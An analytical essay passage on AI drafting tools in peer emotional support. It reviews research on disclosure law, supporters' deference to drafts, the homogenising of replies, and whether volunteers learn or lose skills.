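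Timing is harder to judge because none of these experiments varied it. If seekers learn about the AI before they read, they can decide how much weight to give the reply, but they may never give it a fair chance. A note at the end, like the one on John's messages, lets the reply have some effect first. But the messages in Khadpe and colleagues' experiments were only a few sentences long, so participants probably took in the note and the text almost together. If seekers find out a day later, the reply may already have done some good, but they may also feel tricked, and a study would then be measuring their response to deception as well as to AI.

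A notice could also describe the volunteer's work, but the volunteer and the seeker may care about different things. Kim and colleagues found that supporters' sense of having written a reply depended on whether the message was what they had meant to say and whether they had the final say over the wording, as well as on how much of the text came from the AI. A seeker may care more about whether the volunteer read the post properly. "AI suggested 50% of this reply" would address neither concern. "A volunteer read your post, wrote a reply and used AI to reword part of it" would be more informative, if it was true.

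The software could check some of this by recording which suggestions the volunteer accepted and what they typed, but the record wouldn't show whether they had thought about the seeker. The results for medical advice are a reason not to expect too much from more detailed wording. However, those experiments didn't include a volunteer who had chosen to answer a stranger, and people may give peer supporters more credit for that choice than they give doctors for checking a chatbot.

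Cavalier and colleagues also mention letting each person decide whether to be told. They think this would be ethically reasonable but difficult to run. It may be easier on a service like Koko, whose chatbot could ask each seeker before passing on their post.

### What the law requires

The law gives services little guidance about volunteers. California's AB 3030, enacted in 2024, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices to add a disclaimer when generative AI produces a message about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed it. Such organisations don't run most peer-support apps, so the law probably doesn't reach them. Where it does apply, review by an unlicensed volunteer wouldn't satisfy the exception. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems so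 that people know when they are dealing directly with one, but a message that a volunteer reads and sends doesn't clearly count as direct contact with an AI. The same article requires companies whose systems generate text to mark it in a form that software can detect, except when the tool only assists with standard editing. It requires disclosure to readers only when AI-generated text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule is unlikely to cover a private message of support. The Act's duties for users of AI also exclude personal, non-professional activity, which probably covers most unpaid supporters, although the company that provides the drafting tool may still have duties.

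## Whether supporters defer to the draft

Supporters defer to an AI draft only when they accept its wording instead of judging for themselves what the seeker needs to hear. A supporter who checks the draft against the post and decides that it suits the seeker has not deferred, even if they send it unchanged. The finished reply doesn't show how the supporter decided, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether they deferred.

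### Use, reliance and agreement

Researchers more often measure use (how often people ask for or accept suggestions) and reliance (how much of the final text came from the AI), because software can record them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured both in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They had 118 people from India and the United States write short pieces, for instance about a favourite food or festival, and GPT-4o offered 65 of them suggestions of up to ten words as they typed. Although these 65 people accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions, AI text made up an average of 53% of what the Indians among them wrote and 42% of what the Americans wrote.

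Like HAILEY's usage records, neither figure shows whether the writers thought about what they accepted.

Agreement is harder to separate from deference. A supporter may sincerely agree with "Anyone would find that hard", but nearly everybody would agree with that sentence as a reply to nearly any post. Agreeing with a kind sentence takes much less thought than deciding that the person who posted needs to hear it.

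The clearest way to detect deference is to give supporters some drafts that don't fit the post. Suppose the software misreads "Dana left in March" as the end of a relationship and drafts "I'm so sorry about you and Dana. Heartbreak makes everything harder, even work." A supporter who sends this either hasn't compared it with the post or has trusted the software over their own reading.

Overall acceptance rates can hide this behaviour. For example, two supporters might each send 80% of well-fitting drafts unchanged, while one sends 10% of ill-fitting drafts unchanged and the other sends 70%. If only one draft in twenty is ill-fitting, their overall acceptance rates are similar, at 76.5% and 79.5%.

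Even a careful supporter could miss a less obvious misfit, such as advice for a seeker who only wants company. Researchers could therefore ask supporters to note what they think the seeker needs before showing them the draft. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a simple version of this method. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed.

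People can have good reasons to change their minds, so a study of deference also needs advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used noticeably wrong recommendations in a simulated medical diagnosis. Neither HAILEY's trial nor the PeerPen study deliberately gave supporters unsuitable drafts, so both provide only indirect evidence about deference.

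### Computers as teammates

The media equation's evidence comes from the desert survival experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which students moved their rankings closer to a computer's if they expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer. They seem to have deferred to it, because its ranking wasn't based on any information about deserts. The computer rearranged each student's own ranking by a fixed rule, moving the second item to fifth, for example.

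But the computer also gave sensible-sounding information about each item, for example that a flashlight is the only reliable way to signal after dark. Students may have found this information convincing, so the experiment doesn't show that they stopped judging the advice for themselves.

In a later study, *The media equation and team formation*, Johnson and Gardner (2007) found almost the opposite. They suspected that the "blue team" label had made no difference in the original experiment because there was no rival team, so they divided some of their 60 students into a red team and a blue team. In one condition the teams consisted only of students, and in another each team also included its computers, which had matching coloured cards and screen borders. The remaining students worked individually. Everyone ranked the desert items and rated a passage from a novel, then saw the computer's answers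 and could revise their own.

Across the whole sample, having a computer as a teammate made no significant difference. Johnson and Gardner then separately analysed the 28 students with the most computer experience. In this group, those who had a computer as a teammate thought less of its information than the others did, and their final answers were further from the computer's on both tasks.

Johnson and Gardner had predicted that experienced users would move towards a computer teammate. They attribute the opposite result to the "black sheep effect", in which group members turn against one of their own who lets them down. On this reading, the students still treated the computer as a person, though an unwelcome one. But if following a computer's advice and rejecting it both count as social responses, the media equation makes no useful prediction about deference.

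They also consider a simpler explanation, that students found the idea of a computer teammate ridiculous and rebelled. They reject it because only experienced users reacted this way, but experienced users might well be the most likely to find the idea silly. The result may also be partly due to chance, because the study split 28 people across three conditions, with only about nine in each. And a significant result in only one of two subgroups doesn't prove that the subgroups differ.

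Johnson and Gardner's results are another reason to doubt that calling a drafting tool a teammate would make supporters accept poor drafts. However, participants in the two experiments did not have to reply to a person in distress.

### Writing with PeerPen

Kim and colleagues' study of PeerPen comes closer to the real task. The tool's "Improve" button suggests separate edits to the text in the reply box, with words to remove struck through in red and new words in green. The supporter can accept or ignore each edit. Both "Improve" and "Generate", which writes a full draft, use language models that the researchers trained on exchanges from r/SuicideWatch, using readers' votes as a guide to which replies were good.

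Fifteen people tried PeerPen in interviews of about an hour. Each answered four or five real posts, explaining their choices aloud. They had to try both features at first but could then work as they liked. They posted each reply on the mock-up site and then rated the reply from 1 to 5.

| Quality of the reply | Generated (17 replies) | Revised (54 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 4.82 | 4.80 |
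| Shows empathy | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Builds a connection | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Offers practical guidance | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 4.82 | 4.74 |

These scores are high, but participants were rating replies they had just decided to post, and the results include no unaided replies for comparison. Participants also gave the revised replies an average of 4.33 for preserving what they had meant and 4.22 for preserving their style. The scores on these two questions varied most, so revision seems to have suited some people much better than others.

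Participants felt more like authors when they wrote first and PeerPen revised their text. One, who preferred this order, described the work as about "50-50". Two others, who had mostly edited generated drafts, felt more like proofreaders, and one of them suggested writing something first and letting PeerPen clean it up. Kim and colleagues conclude that ownership depends on more than the amount of AI text. This is plausible, but it rests on a few comments like these, and the study didn't assign some people to write first and others to edit.

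Feeling ownership of a reply is also different from judging it independently. Someone who has reworded every sentence of a draft may feel like its author without having asked whether the advice suits the seeker. A proofreader may reject half of a draft and feel no attachment to it.

Participants did show signs of judgement in the interviews. They complained that some drafts were generic, corrected spelling mistakes and removed wording that didn't sound like them. One said of the output, "It doesn't match my voice". But a researcher was listening and wanted reasons for each decision, which would make almost anyone read more carefully than they would as a volunteer working alone through a queue of posts.

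The tool's design may also affect how well supporters can judge its suggestions. "Improve" showed what it would change but not why, so participants had to guess the reason. A supporter who sees "It's not you" become "Struggling with two people's work doesn't mean you're bad at yours" can tell the second version is fuller. If a note explained that the change answers the seeker's self-criticism, the supporter could check the post and decide whether the seeker needs that answer. Two participants also wanted to tell the tool what they were trying to say before it wrote anything.

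### More replies, less thought

Several participants who normally only read the forums said PeerPen would make them more willing to reply. One felt more comfortable with distressing posts and had "more energy to respond to different things". If this willingness lasted, some posts that now get no reply would get one.

The same participant's biggest concern was that easy drafting "almost detaches someone" from how the other person is feeling. A supporter who struggles for ten minutes over a sentence may spend some of that time imagining how it would feel to read it, but a supporter who is given a draft can reply without doing so. Kim and colleagues distinguish the effort of finding words, which keeps willing people from replying, from the effort of attending to the other person, which is part of the support. A tool that makes it easier to find words could also reduce this attention, because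 people often work out what someone needs while looking for the words.

The supporters who gain the most confidence from AI drafts may also be the least able to reject a bad one. One participant thought PeerPen would be especially useful with high-risk posts, where people panic and might say something dangerous. But a panicking supporter would also find it hard to notice that a draft is wrong. Five other participants were uncomfortable using AI to answer distressing or suicidal posts at all. One said it would feel "like I'm cheating the system, not really helping someone".

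Much of this evidence is what only 15 people expected to happen, after each had used the tool for a single session. All lived in the United States, and most were under 25. The seekers whose posts they answered never received the replies. The participants were also at least willing to try AI assistance, whereas several forums refused to let Kim and colleagues recruit their members. The confidence they reported and the detachment they feared are good reasons to run a longer trial, but these responses can't show how often either would occur.

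### How suggestions steer the writer

Larger experiments have studied how suggestions change what people write, though not in peer support. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. An AI had offered them sentences whenever they paused, and the researchers had prompted it to take one side. During the interviews, participants watched a replay of their writing and explained what they had been thinking.

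They said they had stopped asking themselves "What do I think about this?" and started asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Many accepted a sentence because it was well written and didn't contradict them, then added an example from their own life. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and began pressing the accept key "without reading the entire sentence". This is fairly pure deference, although it came after the participant had checked and liked several suggestions. Supporters could form the same habit with a drafting tool that is usually right.

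Most participants nevertheless felt in control because they could reject or change anything. They were partly right, but they could only choose among the ideas that the AI offered. A supporter who checks a draft for problems will often find none, since supportive drafts are polite and sensible, and may never ask what the person needs from them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. The odds that a writer mentioned a topic were about four times as high if the AI had suggested it at least once, and still 1.65 times as high in the sentences that people composed themselves.

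These odds probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who begins a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the study assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with people around the world.

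AI suggestions can shift the views of people who reject them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions, including people who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

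A draft may anchor a supporter's idea of what the seeker needs even if the supporter rejects its wording and deletes it. The researchers in these experiments deliberately made their assistants one-sided, so an ordinary drafting tool would probably have a weaker effect, but it would still have a slant, for example towards reassurance and advice. In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that people wrote more positively when the software's suggested phrases leaned positive.

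Supporters may defer less to the draft if they write something first. Mor Naaman, who worked on several of these experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. PeerPen's users also preferred to write first, because it made the reply feel like theirs. A service could require this by keeping the draft button inactive until the supporter has typed a sentence about what they want to say.

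### Good replies that sound alike

Suggested text made writing more uniform even before language models could draft whole messages. In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that people who saw suggestions while captioning pictures wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the software hadn't predicted. Arnold's dissertation adds that suggested phrases made writing more predictable than suggested single words did, so tools that suggest whole replies may make it more predictable still.

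Agarwal and colleagues also measured the effect between people. The average similarity between an Indian's and an American's piece on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (the maximum is 1). The change was small on average but easy to detect in some kinds of writing. A program that classified the writers of emails requesting leave as Indian or American was right 83% of the time when the emails were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it.

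The essays about the festival of Diwali show how specific detail was lost when participants wrote with suggestions. One participant, writing alone, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, also mentioned lamps but ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which isn't wrong but could equally describe Christmas.

A similar loss could occur in peer support without anyone sending a bad reply. Suppose four people open the post about Dana's accounts. The first lost a job after complaining about a similar workload, and would warn the seeker to put everything in writing. The second got some work moved to another team by going over their manager's head. The third had panic attacks before work and wishes they had seen a doctor sooner. The fourth has no advice but has also cried in a car park.

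All four supporters type something awkward, try the draft button and get a warm paragraph that suggests asking the manager for a hiring date. Each reasonably decides that the draft is better than their own attempt, but nobody compares it with the other three replies. The seeker receives four well-written replies with the same advice and hears nothing about the lost job, the other team, the doctor or the other car park.

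Experiments on other kinds of writing have found the same trade-off. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites one in which ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more alike. One of PeerPen's users predicted "very monotonous responses" if everyone on Reddit had the tool, and thought the original poster would notice. The template that language models share makes such monotony more likely, because supporters would start from the same sequence of moves even if they never saw each other's drafts.

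The problem could grow over time. PeerPen's models learned partly from forum members' votes, and a later version trained on replies the earlier one drafted would have fewer unusual replies to learn from. This is only a possibility. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that studies of suggested text usually cover single sessions or limited samples. They can't show whether a community's replies converge over months, or whether its members get bored and start ignoring the drafts.

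A tool could also help keep replies varied. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that one general assistant may lead many writers to similar ideas, and compares it with a pair of assistants that have different roles. A support service might more simply have the software check the replies already posted. If three people had suggested talking to the manager, it could prompt the fourth to share something from their own life.

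### Doubt about every reply

Several participants predicted the problem that Kim and colleagues named authorship spillover. One imagined a seeker wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Better drafts wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving seekers fewer clues about which replies a person had written alone.

Seekers' suspicion of AI drafting could mostly harm supporters who never use the tool. Suppose AI drafts 10 of every 100 replies on a service, and seekers suspect half of all replies but can't tell which are drafted. They will suspect about 45 unaided replies and 5 drafted ones, so about nine in ten of the replies they suspect will be unaided. HAILEY's raters did little better than guessing, judging similar shares of unaided and AI-assisted replies to be written by humans.

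The experiments with false AI labels and suspected smart replies make spillover credible, but it is still a prediction. A false label is a much stronger cue than simply knowing that a drafting button exists.

A service introducing a drafting tool could test for spillover by switching the tool on in some forums before others and telling members when it does. If seekers then rated unaided replies lower in the forums with the tool, even replies from supporters who had written there for years, the cause would probably be doubt about who wrote them.

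## Whether supporters learn the skill or lose it

A drafting tool could improve every reply on a service without teaching its volunteers anything. Replies written with the tool show only what the supporter and the software can do together, so researchers have to test supporters without the tool to find out what they have learned.

### The withdrawal test

A convincing trial would randomly assign new supporters to answer posts alone or with AI drafts for several weeks. The researchers would then withdraw the drafts and ask everyone to answer new posts. The people who wrote those posts would rate how well understood each reply made them feel, without knowing which group the supporter had been in.

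The group that writes alone is essential. Suppose supporters' unaided replies average 3 points out of 6 at the start, and their replies with drafts average 4. If they drop back to 3 without the tool, they have lost the help but kept their original skill. But if the supporters who wrote alone have improved to 3.5 over the same period, the drafts have prevented half a point of improvement in the others.

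Some of the new posts should require something other than the usual reassurance and advice, because a supporter who has memorised a template could do well on the rest. The researchers should also count the posts that supporters skip, since people who have come to rely on drafts might write as well as before but give up more often.

Nobody seems to have published such a trial with peer supporters. The HAILEY study didn't have participants write without the tool after using it. *Helping the Helper* describes a program called CARE, which offered 15 counsellors from 7 Cups up to three possible replies at a time during mock chats with researchers. Counsellors clicked on suggestions 75 times and sent them unchanged 45 times. When they edited one, they usually kept nearly all of it and added something. Twelve of the 15 liked being reminded of counselling strategies, and such reminders could plausibly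 help them learn. But each counsellor had only one chat with suggestions and one without, within about an hour, so the study can't show lasting learning.

### Comments on the supporter's own attempt

A later program, also called CARE, comments on replies after the counsellor has sent them. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested it with 94 novices with less than a year's counselling experience. Each had a ten-minute text chat with an AI playing a client, practised for 20 minutes with a second simulated client, and then had a ten-minute chat with a third. A randomly chosen half could read the program's comments during the practice. The comments pointed out strengths and faults, explained them and offered an alternative reply.

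A classifier scored the first and last chats, which participants wrote without comments.

| Share of replies with | Change after practice only (percentage points) | Change after practice with feedback (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflections of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

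People who practised without feedback got worse at empathy, and the 15-point gap between them and the feedback group was large and statistically significant. The evidence on reflections and questions is weaker, because the feedback group improved significantly on both but not by significantly more than the group without feedback.

Louie and colleagues think empathy fell partly because of how the simulated clients behaved. The clients resisted advice, so participants gave less of it. But the clients responded the same way whether or not participants showed empathy, so participants had little reason to keep showing it. The last client was also less forthcoming, which led participants to ask more questions. Both groups met that client, so this may explain why empathy fell but not why the groups differed.

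Real seekers might reward empathy more, but supporters don't seem to learn much from practice on a live service either. TalkLife supporters showed less emotion in their replies after three years. A drafting tool may therefore not need to be very good to do better than supporters writing alone.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran a much larger experiment with 968 American adults. Each had three short conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totaling about a minute and a half, and others did both or neither. They then wrote their next replies themselves.

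A language model scored the conversations. It added points for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding, and subtracted points for giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings. The minute and a half of video raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26.

The gain from coaching was 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues' model of readers' choices predicts that an outside reader would prefer the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when it leads by one point and 65% of the time when it leads by five. For a 2.9-point lead, 58% is therefore a better estimate than the two-thirds they report. The same AI model did both the coaching and the scoring, using the same principles. As in the HAILEY trial, some participants may have learned what that model scores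 highly.

Still, the coached participants did not start to sound like a language model. They used a full phrase recommended by the coach in only 1.3% of conversations, and their use of the template common in AI replies did not increase over the three conversations. This is the best evidence so far that AI can teach people to express empathy without giving them all the same wording.

The coach's advice about self-disclosure is a problem for peer support. Someone who answers every trouble with a longer story about their own is a poor listener, but "Same thing at my last job" may be what a seeker hoped to hear from a peer. To avoid the risk of training supporters to sound like junior counsellors, a service would need a coach that encouraged them to share relevant experience briefly.

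An older experiment suggests that feedback teaches some skills better than others. In *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2019) had 151 people without counselling training practise with a simulated client. All read a short introduction to listening skills, and a random half also got immediate feedback. In the last five minutes, after the feedback was removed, 14.1% of the feedback group's replies reflected what the client had said, compared with 8.0% of the other group's. Both groups asked open questions about equally often. Tanana and colleagues suggest that open questions are easier to learn, since starting with "how" or "why" is often enough.

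None of these three experiments tested people again days or weeks later, and none involved a real seeker.

### Why a draft may teach something else

Suppose a supporter answers the post about Dana's accounts with "You should talk to your manager." A comment could point out that the reply ignores the self-reproach at the end of the post. The supporter has already decided what matters in the post, so they can see what they missed and look for it next time. They could learn the same thing from a finished draft containing "it says nothing about how good you are," but they can also send that draft without noticing the self-reproach it answers.

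People can also learn from good examples. In Louie's experiment, participants who saw more alternative replies with strong empathy during practice showed more empathy in the last chat, even after accounting for their starting level. Kim and colleagues report that PeerPen also helped participants find other ways to communicate support. Louie's participants saw each alternative after writing their own version, so they could compare the two. Supporters might therefore learn more from a draft if they have to write something before seeing it.

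Feedback can discourage supporters, however. One of Louie's participants, who got suggestions on six of seven replies, said "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI" and worried about becoming "a generic text counselor". A volunteer who felt this way might leave, so a trial should also record who stops replying.

### Confidence without skill

Supporters' own reports of whether they have improved are a poor guide, though they are much easier to collect than test results. In Louie's practice-only group, confidence in listening skills rose by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale while empathy fell. The feedback group did better, but its confidence rose less, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

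Kumar and colleagues found that 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scorer agreed in only 9% of cases. A strict scorer could explain part of that gap, but not why people who rated themselves highly scored no better than people who didn't. The extra confidence that most HAILEY users reported is therefore very weak evidence that they had learned anything. It could help seekers, though, if it persuaded hesitant supporters to reply.

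### Skill loss in other work

Researchers have run withdrawal tests on other skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning before the last three. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74%. However, the rules for excluding participants probably left more people who were weak at maths in the AI group. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%.

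How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference, although the groups had scored about the same on a pretest. In peer support, a finished draft is more like an answer, and a comment on the supporter's own attempt is more like a hint.

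*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from a trial with about 1,000 school students. Those given unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics scored 48% higher in practice than those without access, but 17% lower in a later unaided exam. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a tutor designed to guide students instead of just giving them answers largely avoided this harm.

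The same paper cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may also have changed, so AI may not be the cause. But this is probably the closest parallel to peer support, where much of the skill is noticing something important that nobody has pointed out.

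*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which, after each session with an AI, people judged new items without help. Their accuracy on these items fell steadily from week to week.

Other results are less worrying. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which participants kept some of the benefit after the AI was removed, and earlier use did no detectable harm. But the follow-up questions came straight afterwards and were about the same problem, so participants may have remembered the answer without learning how to find it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, though this may be because weaker players were more likely to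 ask.

The danger for supporters may be smaller than these results suggest. In Liu's experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake, so people who worked alone could learn from practice. A supporter who sends a clumsy reply may hear nothing back. If supporters learn little from writing their own replies, they lose less by using AI drafts.

The findings on giving up may apply better to peer support. In Liu's first experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. The gap was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. Skipping a problem is like leaving a post unanswered on a support service, so even a small rise in skipping could matter if the drafting tool broke down or the service withdrew it.

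### What the supporter gains

Helping others may also be good for the helper. Doré, Morris and colleagues (2017) studied Panoply, a peer support website, in *Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions*. Users described their own troubles and could answer other people's by expressing sympathy, offering a reappraisal (another way to see the situation), or choosing from a list of common errors in thinking. Over three weeks, the 84 people who completed the study helped others an average of about 18 times and posted about three troubles of their own.

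People who helped others more, relative to how much they posted, had larger drops in depression symptoms. They also used reappraisal more in their own lives. How often people posted their own troubles predicted neither change.

These users chose how much to help others, so people who were already recovering may have helped more because they had more energy for it. That remains possible even though the helpers had not started out less depressed than the others. A randomised trial compared Panoply users as a whole with people who wrote privately about their troubles on a similar website. Depressive symptoms fell about as much in both groups, but Panoply increased reappraisal more.

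*Understanding the benefits of extrinsic emotion regulation in depression* (Massarwe and Cohen, 2023) reviews research on people who help others manage their feelings. In one study it covers, three weeks of training in suggesting reappraisals to strangers reduced distress and low mood during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it also cites evidence that supporting a stranger can be exhausting, especially for people who worry about whether their support is working. A drafting tool might spare these supporters some of the strain and keep them helping for longer.

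Whether supporters would benefit as much from using AI drafts as from writing their own replies depends partly on where the benefit comes from. Doré and colleagues point to research suggesting that people learn a skill better when they produce the content themselves. Yet in their own data, picking thinking errors from a list predicted about as much improvement as writing messages. Picking from a list requires no writing, but the helper still has to read the post and decide what has gone wrong in the other person's thinking. The similarity only hints that judgement matters more than phrasing, because the estimates were imprecise and people who did more of one kind of helping tended to do more of the others.

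Users whose messages contained more instances of "you" and "your" went on to use reappraisal more in their own lives, perhaps because they were paying closer attention to the other person's perspective. Receiving such messages had no detectable link with reappraisal. An AI draft may also use "you" often, but a supporter who sends it may not have thought about the seeker at all.

The closest experiment on composing, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), asked 401 people to write about things they were grateful for or to write a thank-you letter. An AI either suggested words as they typed or asked questions to help them think. Positive feelings increased more among those who got suggested words, but people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of and control over what they had written.

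So people can feel better after writing even if they don't find every word themselves. But the study had no group without AI, and feeling better for a few minutes isn't the same as learning to manage one's emotions. The participants were also writing about their own lives, so they already knew what they were grateful for. A supporter has to work out what a stranger needs, and a full draft can let them skip that step.

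A withdrawal trial could test this by also tracking supporters' own mood and use of reappraisal. Some supporters would write the whole reply, some would state in a sentence what the seeker needs and let the software write the reply, and some would only approve finished drafts. If those who wrote one sentence benefited as much as those who wrote everything, a service could leave the phrasing to software without reducing what its volunteers gain from helping.
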